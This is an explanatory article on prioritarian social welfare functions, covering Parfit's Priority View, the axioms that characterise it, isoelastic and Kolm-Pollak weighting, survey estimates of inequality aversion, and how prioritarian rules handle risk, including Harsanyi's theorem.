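# Prioritarian social welfare functions

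## What a prioritarian social welfare function is and why anyone would use one

A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of individual well-being numbers, one per person, into a single score for the group. Economists and philosophers use these functions to rank outcomes, or possible states of the world, such as the results of two tax systems or two ways to spend a health budget. The most familiar is the utilitarian sum, which adds the numbers. A prioritarian social welfare function also adds, but it first converts each person's number using a function that rises less steeply at higher levels of well-being. As a result, a gain to someone badly off raises the score more than an equal gain to someone well off.

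The idea is much younger than utilitarianism. *Prioritarianism in Practice* (Adler and Norheim 2022) dates its use in welfare economics to the 1970s. Economists working on optimal taxation and the measurement of inequality were then starting to rely more on social welfare functions, and concave sums of this kind were among those they studied. A handful of philosophers discussed the idea in the early 1980s, but wide debate began only after November 1991, when Derek Parfit of Oxford lectured at the University of Kansas on what he called the Priority View. Later writers came to call it "prioritarianism".

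### What goes in and what comes out

Take a fixed population of N people, and write w₁(x) for the well-being of person 1 in outcome x, w₂(x) for that of person 2, and so on. The numbers have to support comparisons of levels (Ann is worse off than Ben) and also of differences (Ann would gain as much as Ben would lose). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), they measure how well a whole life goes. Three rules for scoring an outcome are then:

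- Utilitarian sum: w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + w_N(x)
- Maximin: the smallest of w₁(x), w₂(x), …, w_N(x)
- Prioritarian: g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(w_N(x))

The outcome with the higher score is the better one. The transformation function g in the prioritarian formula must be strictly increasing, so that more well-being always raises the score, and strictly concave, so that each further unit raises it by less than the unit before. The square root, for example, turns a rise from 4 to 5 into a gain of 0.236 and a rise from 100 to 101 into a gain of 0.050, so the same unit counts almost five times as much for the worse-off person. Different choices of g can give different rankings, so prioritarianism is a family of rules. The rules in one widely used group, the isoelastic family, differ only in the degree of priority, γ. They start with the utilitarian sum and approach maximin as γ increases.

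The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. If we define a new measure of well-being equal to g(w), the prioritarian score becomes a plain sum of the new numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard answer: the two measures assign different sizes to people's gains and losses, and a measure of well-being should be plausible on its own account, before anyone decides how to distribute well-being. The answer works, but it requires an independent way to tell whether two gains are equal. Someone who lacks one cannot tell a prioritarian from a utilitarian.

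The inputs are also hard to collect. In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of the legal scholar's 2012 book defending prioritarian policy analysis, Voorhoeve compares a prioritarian function with the fixed cost-per-life-year test that health authorities in England and Wales apply to treatments. That test requires only the average improvement in health, whereas a prioritarian function requires data on how well off each affected person would be with and without the treatment. For many treatments, even the average is unavailable.

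### Nagel's two children

Parfit (1995) built his lecture *Equality or Priority?* around a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the other would from the city. In Parfit's numbers, the city gives the healthy child 20 and the other 10, and the suburb gives them 25 and 9.

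Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, although the benefit is smaller. The utilitarian sum ranks the suburb higher and maximin ranks the city higher. Prioritarian functions divide, as three choices of g show:

| Rule | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Maximin | 10 | 9 | City |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = √w | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
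| Prioritarian, g(w) = ln w | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = −1/w | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |

So giving priority to the worse off does not by itself imply Nagel's conclusion. The healthy child has five units at stake and the other child has one, so the other child's interest outweighs the healthy child's only if g is strongly concave. Parfit made the general point that the view does not specify how much priority to give the worse off, and that large enough benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off.

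He was firmer about the units. A rise from 99 to 100 must benefit a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10, or it makes no sense to ask whether the second benefit matters more. The units therefore cannot be money. An extra pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that alone gives a utilitarian reason to redistribute. The prioritarian claim is separate from this effect and applies to well-being itself, which in Parfit's phrase has "diminishing marginal moral importance". The utilitarian reason also has exceptions. Some badly off people, such as some with severe mental illness, may benefit less from each unit of resources, and a utilitarian must then give the resources to others. A prioritarian still gives extra weight to benefits to these people because they are badly off.

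### Priority without equality

Nagel described the choice of the city as egalitarian. Parfit's main contribution was to separate two reasons for making it. A parent might think it bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other. Or the parent might be indifferent to the gap but hold that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". On this second view, what matters is each person's absolute level, so the second child's claim would be just as strong if there were no sibling. Parfit compared this to people high up a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

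The two reasons differ most clearly in how they fare against what Parfit named the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. Suppose some people are blind and others sighted, and a disaster blinds the sighted. Nobody gains, but an egalitarian must still say that the new situation is better in one way. Few egalitarians would want the disaster, since they also care about how well people fare, and they can say that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit (2012) argued that this reply doesn't answer the objection, because a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better even when its final verdicts are acceptable. For a prioritarian, the disaster is not better in any way, because it lowers g(w) for some people and raises it for no one.

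Larry Temkin, the philosopher who has done most to defend egalitarianism, accepts the implication that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He says this is no reason to blind anybody, because equality is one value among several. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) says the first world is worse in comparative fairness, because it is unfair for one person to be worse off than another through no choice or fault of their own.

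He also argues against a premise he thinks the objection silently relies on, that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of his counterexamples. A woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be barely worth living, or wait two months and have a different child, who will be happy. Conceiving now seems the worse choice. Yet it is not worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist, or for the second, who will never exist if she conceives now.

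Nils Holtug has offered prioritarians two replies. One is to drop the premise and keep the objection. Compare an outcome with levels (1, 1, 5, 5) to one with levels (3, 7, 10, 15). The first outcome is more equal, but everyone in it is worse off. It is odd to count its greater equality in its favour as a matter of distributive justice, whatever one thinks of the general premise. The other reply widens the premise to include people who would exist in only one of the outcomes, so waiting would be better for the happy child. This requires that existing can be better for someone than never existing, which many philosophers deny, so the first reply is safer. It is also close to Parfit's position. He thought the premise about "worse for someone" was weaker than the objection it was supposed to support, and he judged the objection forceful but not decisive.

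This quarrel matters less to the choice of a social welfare function than its fame suggests. Prioritarians and moderate egalitarians agree that the disaster makes things worse overall. Their agreement can go further, because the Decomposition Theorem shows that any prioritarian score can be rewritten as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, without changing the ranking. If g is the square root, the outcome (1, 9) scores 1 + 3 = 4, the same as two people at 4 each. Total well-being is 10 in the first case and 8 in the second, so the penalty for inequality is 2. Somebody with wholly egalitarian motives could therefore adopt this function. To find a disagreement about rankings, one has to look at the formal conditions that a rule meets.

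### Five axioms and the rules that break them

The usual conditions are easiest to grasp with short lists of well-being levels.

- Strong Pareto: if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the outcome is better. (3, 9, 2, 7) is better than (3, 9, 1, 7).
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who occupies which level. (3, 9, 1, 7) and (9, 7, 3, 1) are equally good.
- Pigou-Dalton principle: moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person, so that the gap shrinks, improves the outcome. (7, 5, 25, 5) is better than (10, 2, 25, 5), because three units have gone from the first person to the second.
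- Separability: the ranking of two outcomes does not depend on the well-being of people unaffected by the choice between them. If (6, 6, 1, 1) is better than (9, 4, 1, 1), then (6, 6, 40, 70) is better than (9, 4, 40, 70).
- Continuity: small enough changes do not overturn a strict ranking. If (1, 9, 12, 15) is better than (1, 7, 50, 100), it stays better when everyone in it loses some sufficiently tiny amount.

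Maximin fails Strong Pareto because it ranks (1, 5) and (1, 9) as equally good. Most comparisons therefore use leximin, which breaks ties between the worst off by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Leximin yields a ranking but no numerical score. Another rival, the rank-weighted rule or generalised Gini, sorts people from worst off to best off, multiplies their well-being levels by fixed weights that decrease in that order, and adds the results. A further rival, the threshold rule, which philosophers call sufficientarian, gives absolute priority to people below some level of "enough". It applies a concave function to well-being up to that level and uses the plain sum of well-being above it only to break ties. A variant also applies the concave function above the threshold.

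All the rules in the table below satisfy Strong Pareto and Anonymity.

| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted (generalised Gini) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold (sufficientarian) | No | Yes | No |
| Threshold with priority above it | Yes | Yes | No |

Only one row has three yeses, and this doesn't depend on which rankings the table includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a ranking must be prioritarian if it depends only on well-being and satisfies Strong Pareto, Anonymity and the other three conditions. The case for prioritarian rankings is therefore as strong as the case for each condition, and each condition has opponents.

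Leximin violates Continuity because it gives absolute priority to the worse off. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100), since the worst off tie and 9 exceeds 7, but taking a millionth off everyone in the first outcome reverses the ranking. The absolute priority is a more substantive problem than the discontinuity. Suppose Darsh has a serious chronic illness and tension headaches, while thousands of others have only the illness. If a pill can either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure all the others, leximin gives it to Darsh, however many others there are. Parfit made a similar complaint about John Rawls, whose difference principle requires a society to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. Someone who is not troubled by relative standing has no evident reason to let the smallest benefit to the worst off outweigh any benefit to people who are better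 off, and Parfit called this "implausibly extreme" as a pure view about priority. He thought Rawls needed a concern for equality to explain it.

Christoph Lumer, in a paper in Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri's *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (2021), describes prioritarianism as a synthesis of two extremes, leximin and utilitarianism. It keeps leximin's concern for the badly off and utilitarianism's readiness to count everybody's gains, because the weight on a gain shrinks as people do better but never reaches zero. The Darsh case is an argument against absolute priority, but not against every rule that violates Continuity. For example, one could rank outcomes by one concave sum and break exact ties with another. This rule would violate Continuity without giving absolute priority to the worse off, though nobody seems to have worked out whether there is any reason to want it.

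Threshold rules are also absolutist. If the threshold is 10, the outcome (10, 50) is better than (10, 20), but (9.99, 50) is worse than (10, 20), because a loss of a hundredth of a unit below the threshold outweighs a gain of thirty units above it. These rules also ignore transfers between people above the threshold, so they rank (30, 12) and (25, 17) as equally good. Roger Crisp, who defends a view of this type, thinks this is correct. In his Beverly Hills case, one can give fine wine to 10 Rich people, raising each from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. Crisp holds that the Rich have no priority. But a prioritarian need not give the wine to the Rich. With the square root as g, a Rich person's gain counts about 6 per cent more than a Super-rich person's, so the total weighted gain is more than nine hundred times larger if the wine goes to the Super-rich.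 The dispute is over that 6 per cent, and intuitions about wine are a poor way to measure it. Temkin adds that readers probably picture people who have different amounts of money but are equally well off, in which case nobody would expect a difference in priority.

Rank-weighted rules are more serious alternatives because they are continuous, favour the worse off and give nobody absolute priority. Their weakness appears when the population includes someone remote. Suppose Able and Baker live on Earth, and Rick lives on Mars, where nothing they do can affect him. The weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best off.

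| Outcome | Able | Baker | Rick | Rank-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| y | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| x* | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| y* | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

With Rick at 70, Able is the worst off. His gain of 4 counts triple, making 12, which exceeds Baker's loss of 10, so y is better. With Rick at 10, Able is in the middle and his gain counts only double, making 8, which is less than Baker's loss, so x* is better. The ranking of the two options has reversed because of Rick, who lives on another planet and is unaffected by the choice. A prioritarian may favour either option, depending on g, but must favour the same one in both cases. In an earlier book, Parfit raised the same kind of objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by mean well-being. He argued that how well the ancient Egyptians lived cannot bear on whether to have a child today.

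### Competing claims

Adler tries to give a positive reason for prioritising the worse off, beyond the strange behaviour of rivals, by asking what each person could say for or against an outcome. In Voorhoeve's summary of the argument, a person has a claim in favour of an outcome if and only if he is better off in it than in the alternative. The claim is stronger the more he stands to gain and the lower the level from which he would gain. The fairer outcome is the one with the greater total of claims, weighted by strength.

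Suppose Arthur and Bob would have well-being levels of 8 and 3 in one outcome and 9 and 2 in the other. Each has one unit at stake. If levels affect the strength of claims at all, Bob's claim is stronger because he is worse off, so the first outcome is better, as the Pigou-Dalton principle requires. Separability also follows, because unaffected people have no claim and Adler sees no reason for Bob's claim to depend on how a third person fares, beyond any effect that person has on Bob's own well-being.

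A utilitarian can reject that "if" and reply that the strength of a claim depends only on the size of the gain. Under the corresponding axiom, Difference Comparison, when two people's interests conflict and nobody else is affected, the better outcome is the one favoured by the person with more at stake, and the outcomes are equally good if the stakes are equal. Any ranking based on well-being alone that satisfies this axiom must be utilitarian. Adler appeals here to the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss in the way that a later gain can make up for an earlier loss within one life. This idea explains why distribution might matter but does not prove that it must, and the argument has no further premise to persuade a reader who is not already inclined to favour Bob.

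Egalitarians object to Separability. Temkin imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version, the inhabitants are far better off than everyone else in the universe; in another, they are far worse off. Their well-being and their gain from the asteroid are the same in both versions, so a prioritarian function assigns the same value to diverting it in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice when the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else.

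According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prioritarians answer that the two versions differ in what there is to regret. When the inhabitants are the luckiest people in the universe, it is a pity that the asteroid cannot go to a poorer planet, where the minerals would do more good. This explains some of the unease about helping the fortunate, but not Temkin's judgement about the sacrifice, since a better option that is out of reach gives the travellers no reason to sacrifice less for the one they have. Anyone who shares that judgement has to reject Separability and then explain why Rick's level should not count in the choice between Able and Baker.

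## How the extra weight is calculated and how large it should be

Any strictly concave transformation function g satisfies all five axioms, so accepting them commits someone to a prioritarian sum but not to a particular g. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Theory of Prioritarianism*, describe two main families of functions, the isoelastic (or Atkinson) and the Kolm-Pollak. In each, a single number sets the strength of the priority.

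### The isoelastic formula

An isoelastic social welfare function scores an outcome as

(w₁^(1−γ) + w₂^(1−γ) + … + w_N^(1−γ)) / (1 − γ)

where γ, the degree of priority, is zero or more. At γ = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms takes its place; the rankings for values of γ just above and just below 1 converge on it. Adding logarithms puts outcomes in the same order as multiplying the well-being levels together. When γ is above 1, w^(1−γ) falls as w rises, and dividing by the negative number 1 − γ turns the score the right way up.

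The weight on a small gain is the slope of g, which here is w^(−γ). If one person is K times as well off as another, a small gain to the worse-off person counts K^γ times as much. A small gain to a person at 2 therefore counts 8 times as much as the same gain to a person at 16 when γ = 1, 64 times when γ = 2, and about a billion times when γ = 10. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that the rankings approach leximin as γ grows without limit. No finite γ produces leximin, because the weight on the better-off person never reaches zero.

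Calculating the value of a larger gain requires the full formula, because the weight changes as the person's well-being rises. The chapter *Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics*, in Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, gives an example with three people whose well-being levels are 2, 4 and 16. Raising the first person from 2 to 4 adds as much to the logarithmic score as raising the second from 4 to 8, although the second gain is twice as large, because doubling anyone's well-being adds the same amount to the score.

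In the same chapter, a city planning committee chooses between three projects. A health clinic would leave Ana, Ben and Cara at (6, 8, 4), an education programme at (8, 6, 5) and a park at (3, 7, 10).

| Rule | Clinic | Education | Park | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (sum) | 18 | 19 | 20 | Park |
| γ = 0.5 | 14.56 | 15.03 | 15.08 | Park |
| γ = 1 (shown as a product) | 192 | 240 | 210 | Education |
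| γ = 2 | −0.542 | −0.492 | −0.576 | Education |
| Maximin | 4 | 5 | 3 | Education |

The park ranks higher than the education programme until γ reaches about 0.57, when the order reverses. Reversing the ranking in Nagel's case takes much more priority for the worse off. With Parfit's numbers, the city ranks above the suburb only when γ exceeds about 1.9.

The clinic does not rank first at any γ. It gives 4, 6 and 8, from worst off to best off, while the education programme gives 5, 6 and 8, so every rule that satisfies Strong Pareto and Anonymity ranks the education programme higher. The chapter later ranks the clinic first under maximin, but only because it misstates the three minima as 6, 5 and 4. It also counts maximin as a special case of prioritarianism, but maximin does not meet the strict definition because no strictly concave g produces it.

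### Where the scale starts

Suppose the committee's analyst had put the zero of the well-being scale ten units lower, so that every number rose by 10. This would not change anyone's gains or losses, or the order of the sums. But the products would become 4,032 for the clinic, 4,320 for the education programme and 4,420 for the park, so the logarithmic rule would rank the park first. The education programme would need a γ of about 1.6 to rank first, instead of 0.57.

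Isoelastic weights depend on ratios of well-being. Ratios are meaningless on a scale that measures only levels and differences, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Such a scale is enough for a utilitarian comparing outcomes with the same population. An isoelastic prioritarian must also decide what level of well-being counts as zero, which Adler and Treich treat as a further ethical choice.

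As a person's level approaches zero, the weight w^(−γ) grows without limit for any positive γ, so anyone at zero has the absolute priority that prioritarians object to in leximin. The formula also requires that nobody fall below zero. With γ = 0.5 it would need the square root of a negative number. With γ = 2 it gives an answer, but the curve is convex below zero and so favours the better off among people there. Adler and Treich therefore suggest setting zero at or below the worst life in any of the outcomes, for instance at or below bare subsistence. They concede that this is disputable, since the worst possible life may be an odd point from which to measure how many times better off one ordinary person is than another.

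An example with money shows how much the choice of zero point can matter. Let well-being be the logarithm of a person's annual consumption, and compare people who consume $1,000 and $100,000. For a utilitarian, an extra dollar does 100 times as much good for the poorer person, wherever zero is set. For a prioritarian with γ = 1, the ratio is 300 if zero well-being corresponds to $100 a year and 200 if it corresponds to $10. The diminishing value of money accounts for the factor of 100. Priority multiplies this by 3 or 2, and only that multiplier depends on the zero point.

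The same choice affects climate policy through the discount rate that economists apply to future consumption. In Adler and Treich's simple model, with logarithmic well-being and no discounting of well-being itself, consumption growth of 2 per cent a year gives a utilitarian discount rate of 2 per cent. At γ = 1 the rate is about 2.9 per cent if people today consume ten times the zero level, and 3.8 per cent if they consume three times the zero level. Priority favours the present generation here because the model assumes that later generations will be richer.

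### The Kolm-Pollak alternative

The Kolm-Pollak family avoids the zero-point problem. It uses g(w) = −e^(−kw), where k is a positive number that has the same role as γ. Adding 10 to everyone's well-being multiplies every term by the same factor, e^(−10k), so the ranking doesn't change. The function also works for negative levels of well-being.

In this family, the relative weight of two people depends on the difference between their well-being levels, not on their ratio. With k = 0.1, a person ten units below another gets about 2.7 times the weight, whether the two are at 10 and 20 or at 90 and 100. The logarithmic rule would give the worse-off person twice the weight in the first pair and only 1.1 times in the second.

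The drawback is that the ranking can depend on the size of the unit. At k = 0.06 the park beats the education programme, but if the analyst doubles every number, which is like switching from feet to half-feet, the education programme wins. Adler and Treich count this against every family except the isoelastic. Changing only the unit preserves all comparisons of levels, differences and ratios, so it is hard to see what further fact about well-being could justify ranking the projects differently.

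Lumer (2005), in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions*, nevertheless argues that exponential functions capture prioritarian intuitions best. He excludes infinite weight at the bottom of the scale, which rules out the isoelastic formula if lives can come close to zero. He also defines both ends of his scale, with 0 as a life equivalent to never having lived and 1 as a life so good that hardly anyone in a society attains it. This supplies the unit that an exponential function needs, but it requires a second judgement about which lives to use as markers. Every prioritarian function needs some information of this kind, because none gives the same rankings regardless of both where the zero is set and which unit is used.

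### Is it only utilitarianism relabelled?

All this assumes that differences in well-being have definite sizes before they are weighted. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, doubts that prioritarianism is intelligible. The paper abridges arguments from his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*.

In the textbook's three-person example, a prioritarian who uses logarithms holds that going from 4 to 8 is twice as large a benefit as going from 2 to 4, but that the two improve the outcome equally because the smaller benefit goes to someone worse off. A utilitarian can relabel the levels 2, 4 and 8 as 1, 2 and 3, which makes the two benefits the same size and therefore equal improvements. The prioritarian and the utilitarian will then agree about every choice between outcomes and disagree only about whether going from 4 to 8 is really a larger benefit than going from 2 to 4.

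The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a measure of well-being must be plausible on its own account, but this does not settle where the measure should come from. Economists often derive it from people's choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between 4 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 8, this method places 4 halfway between 2 and 8, as the utilitarian's relabelled scale does. A prioritarian who accepts the method must apply a concave g to the relabelled numbers, and so will still disagree with the utilitarian about some choices.

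But a prioritarian may reject using gambles to measure well-being. Perhaps 4 really is closer to 2, and the person is just cautious about losing well-being. The prioritarian then has to measure benefits another way, such as by people's direct judgements about how much better one life is than another. Either way, we can't interpret a value of γ until we have chosen a measure of well-being.

### Choosing γ by thought experiment

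Adler and Treich regard γ as an ethical parameter, which a person might set by thinking about imaginary cases. One kind of case is a leaky transfer, in which some well-being is lost as it passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one. If the better-off person has K times the well-being of the other, a small transfer breaks even when a share 1/K^γ of it arrives. With K = 2, all of it must arrive if γ = 0, half if γ = 1 and a quarter if γ = 2.

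Someone who would accept a small transfer from a person twice as well off as the recipient, as long as at least a third arrives, has a γ of about 1.6. The isoelastic formula then implies that if the better-off person is ten times as well off, a small transfer is worthwhile even when 97 per cent of it is lost. Someone who finds that excessive can either lower γ, which means revising the first answer, or conclude that the isoelastic curve has the wrong shape. A single case therefore can't fix γ reliably, and one has to check whether the answers are consistent across several ratios.

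### What surveys have found about income

Most surveys ask about income or health, not well-being. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, describe a representative survey in Finland by Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010) that used two methods on the same respondents. The first was a leaky transfer, in which the government would raise taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month to help people with less than €800. In one version, only €25 of every €100 would reach them. The second offered a choice between two wage distributions, one more equal and the other with a higher average.

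The median aversion to unequal incomes was below 0.5 when estimated from the transfer question and above 3 when estimated from the wage question. Schokkaert and Tarroux report similar gaps in other studies. They suggest that respondents may favour whatever looks like the status quo, or that a question about taxes makes them think of rewards for effort and distrust of government. Either way, the wording of the question shifts the estimate across most of the range under debate.

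Neither figure is a value of γ. Because an extra euro usually does more for a poor person, a utilitarian will also accept some leakage between rich and poor. A model that Adler and Treich use shows how the two effects combine. Let well-being be proportional to c^(1−α), where c is consumption and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast money loses value to a person as he gets richer. Put zero well-being at zero consumption. The total aversion to unequal consumption, which Schokkaert and Tarroux call e in the case of income, is then

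e = α + γ(1 − α)

If α = 0.5, an e of 0.5 means that γ is zero and the respondent is a utilitarian, while an e of 3 means that γ is 5. On that assumption, respondents give no priority to the worse off according to one of the Finnish methods and very strong priority according to the other.

### What surveys have found about health

Years of healthy life are closer to well-being than euros are. Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026), in *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, told American adults that the richest fifth of the population could expect 72 healthy years and the poorest fifth 58. Respondents then made seven choices between two government programmes. Programme A always added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Programme B always added 3 years for the richest fifth, while the number it added for the poorest fell by one with each choice, from 8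 to 2.

The point at which a respondent switches from B to A shows how much priority they give the poorest. The median respondent still chose B when it gave the poorest one year more than A and the richest four years fewer, and switched when B no longer benefited the poorest. This corresponds to an isoelastic parameter of 9.1. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (Robson, Asaria and colleagues, 2016) had found a median of 10.95 in an online survey of 244 people. In both countries the median respondent valued a health gain to the poorest fifth six to seven times as highly as the same gain to the richest.

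A parameter γ of 9.1 is less close to maximin than it sounds, because the two groups are close together. The ratio of 72 to 58 is only 1.24, and 1.24 to the power 9.1 is about 7. If one person were twice as well off as another, the same parameter would produce a weight of about 550, which few respondents can have had in mind. The parameter also depends on the zero point. If one counted healthy years from 50 instead of from birth, the levels would be 22 and 8, and a γ of about 2 would give the same sevenfold weight. The finding is therefore the sevenfold weight, and the 9.1 does not carry over to a different scale.

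There is also reason to doubt that the median represents a common view. Shimamoto and colleagues analysed only 440 of their 965 respondents because they counted the others' answers as inconsistent. Of the 440, 154 chose B every time, even in the last question, where it was worse for both groups. Another 132 chose A every time, even in the first question, where B offered more to the poorest and more in total. No positive γ fits either set of answers, and some of these people may have ticked the same box seven times without considering the options. Only about a fifth of the 440 gave answers that a finite, positive γ can describe, and the median falls among them because there are large groups on either side.

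Respondents' answers also depend on how a survey describes the groups. When one group is both poorer and less healthy, respondents may be reacting to the poverty as well as the ill health. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, lists aversion parameters of roughly 11 to 29 from studies that compared rich and poor groups and found aversion, and 5.8 to 7.6 from a study with neutral labels. Two of the 15 studies found no aversion.

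Estimates of γ presuppose that people rank outcomes by summing some concave function, and many do not. Schokkaert and Tarroux report an experiment in which Amiel and Cowell (1999) asked 620 students in five cities to compare income lists such as (1, 4, 7, 10, 13) and (1, 5, 6, 10, 13). The second list differs by a transfer from the third person to the second, so the Pigou-Dalton principle, applied to income, favours it. Only 47 per cent of the students' answers agreed with the principle when the question used numbers, and 33 per cent when it stated the principle in words. Many students apparently disliked that the poorest person falls further behind the next poorest. This is compatible with a prioritarian function if they think falling behind makes a poor person's life worse. If they are instead judging the distribution itself, their view conflicts with Separability, and no value of γ will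 reproduce it.

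## How it ranks risky choices and populations of different sizes

So far, every option has led to one known outcome. Decision-makers usually know only what might happen and how likely it is. They can then apply the transformation function at more than one point in the calculation, and the ranking depends on which point they choose.

Suppose a coin toss will leave Carlie with a well-being of 80 and Dave with 20 if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The alternative is 50 each for certain. Most writers measure a risky option's value to a person by its expected well-being, the probability-weighted average of the possible levels. By this measure, both options are worth 50 to each person.

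### Three ways to apply the function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three prioritarian rules for risky options:

- Ex post: score each possible outcome with the prioritarian sum, then take the expected value of the scores.
- Ex ante: calculate each person's expected well-being, apply g to it, then add the results.
- Expected equally distributed equivalent: for each possible outcome, find the single level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it, then take the expected value of those levels.

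With the square root as g, they score the two options as follows.

| Rule | Coin toss | 50 each for certain | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.42 | 14.14 | Certain |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 14.14 | Neither |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 45 | 50 | Certain |

The figure is 45 because two people at 45 have the same total square-root score as one person at 80 and another at 20. The ex ante rule is indifferent because Carlie and Dave have equally good chances, even though one of them is sure to end up at 20.

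Four conditions bring out what each rule gives up.

- Expected utility: each outcome has a value, higher for better outcomes, and risky options rank by their expected value.
- State Dominance: an option is better if its outcome is better however the uncertainty turns out.
- Ex Ante Pareto: if a risky option is better in expectation for someone and worse for nobody, it is the better option; if it is equally good for everyone, it is equally good overall.
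- Separability under risk: the ranking does not depend on the well-being of people whom the choice is sure not to affect.

| Rule | Expected utility | State Dominance | Ex Ante Pareto | Separability under risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equally distributed equivalent | Yes | Yes | Only if everyone shares the same fate | No |

No prioritarian rule can satisfy both State Dominance and Ex Ante Pareto. If we lower the certain option to 46 each, it scores 13.57 with the square root, while (80, 20) and (20, 80) each score 13.42. The certain option then has the better outcome on both heads and tails, so State Dominance requires us to choose it. But the toss gives Carlie and Dave an expected 50 each, so Ex Ante Pareto requires us to toss. The same conflict arises with any other prioritarian g, though the certain amount may differ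 from 46. By the Pigou-Dalton principle, (50, 50) is better than (80, 20), and by Continuity some equal outcome slightly below 50 is better too.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, uses climate change to show a problem with abandoning State Dominance. Suppose that in one scenario the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in another the reverse happens. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. If nobody knows which scenario will occur, everyone's expected well-being may be no lower than before. Climate change then counts as harmless under the ex ante rule, but it will count as a catastrophe under the same rule once it is known which scenario has occurred.

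The ex post rule has a different weakness, which is that it can violate Pareto even when no inequality is possible. Suppose the toss instead gives Carlie and Dave 80 each on heads and 20 each on tails. They always end up equal, and each still expects 50. The ex post score is still 13.42, so the rule still ranks 46 for certain above the gamble. Fleurbaey calls this violation "extreme and hard to justify", because a concern about unequal results cannot explain it.

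The shared gamble scores its full 50 under the equally distributed equivalent, and Fleurbaey argues that anyone who wants to avoid both problems has to use this measure. He replaces each possible outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same level of well-being. By dominance reasoning, this cannot make the option better or worse. Everyone now faces the same risk, so if we should respect their shared expected well-being in that situation, the option's score must be the expected value of these equal levels.

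This rule violates Separability. Suppose Ann can have 49 for certain or an even chance of 121 or 1, and the only other person who ever lived is Bob, now dead. If Bob's life went at level 16, the gamble scores 31.25 and the certain option 30.25. If it went at level 100, the gamble scores 70.25 and the certain option 72.25. Ann's best choice therefore depends on how well Bob lived, much as the choice between Able and Baker depended on Rick under rank-weighted rules. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that the only versions of the rule that ignore the dead are the utilitarian sum and a special multiplicative form, which allows every degree of inequality aversion only if individual well-being stays within certain limits.

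### Harsanyi's theorem

A utilitarian has none of these troubles. The sum of everyone's expected well-being equals the expected value of the total, so ranking risky options by that number satisfies all four conditions. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the theorem that turns this into an argument against everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* list the premises of one version:

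- Risky options rank by expected utility.
- There is a measure of well-being that supports comparisons of levels and differences.
- A risky option is better for a person if and only if it gives that person a higher expected value on this measure.
- Ex Ante Pareto holds.
- Anonymity holds.

It follows that the ranking of outcomes is the utilitarian sum.

The proof starts with the coin toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80). Anonymity implies that these outcomes are equally good, so the toss is exactly as good as (80, 20) for certain. Ex Ante Pareto implies that the toss is also exactly as good as (50, 50). So (80, 20) and (50, 50) are equally good, which contradicts Pigou-Dalton. In a larger population, a lottery can give everyone an equal chance of each position in an outcome. By the same reasoning, any outcome is as good as one in which everyone has the average, so only the total matters for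 a fixed population.

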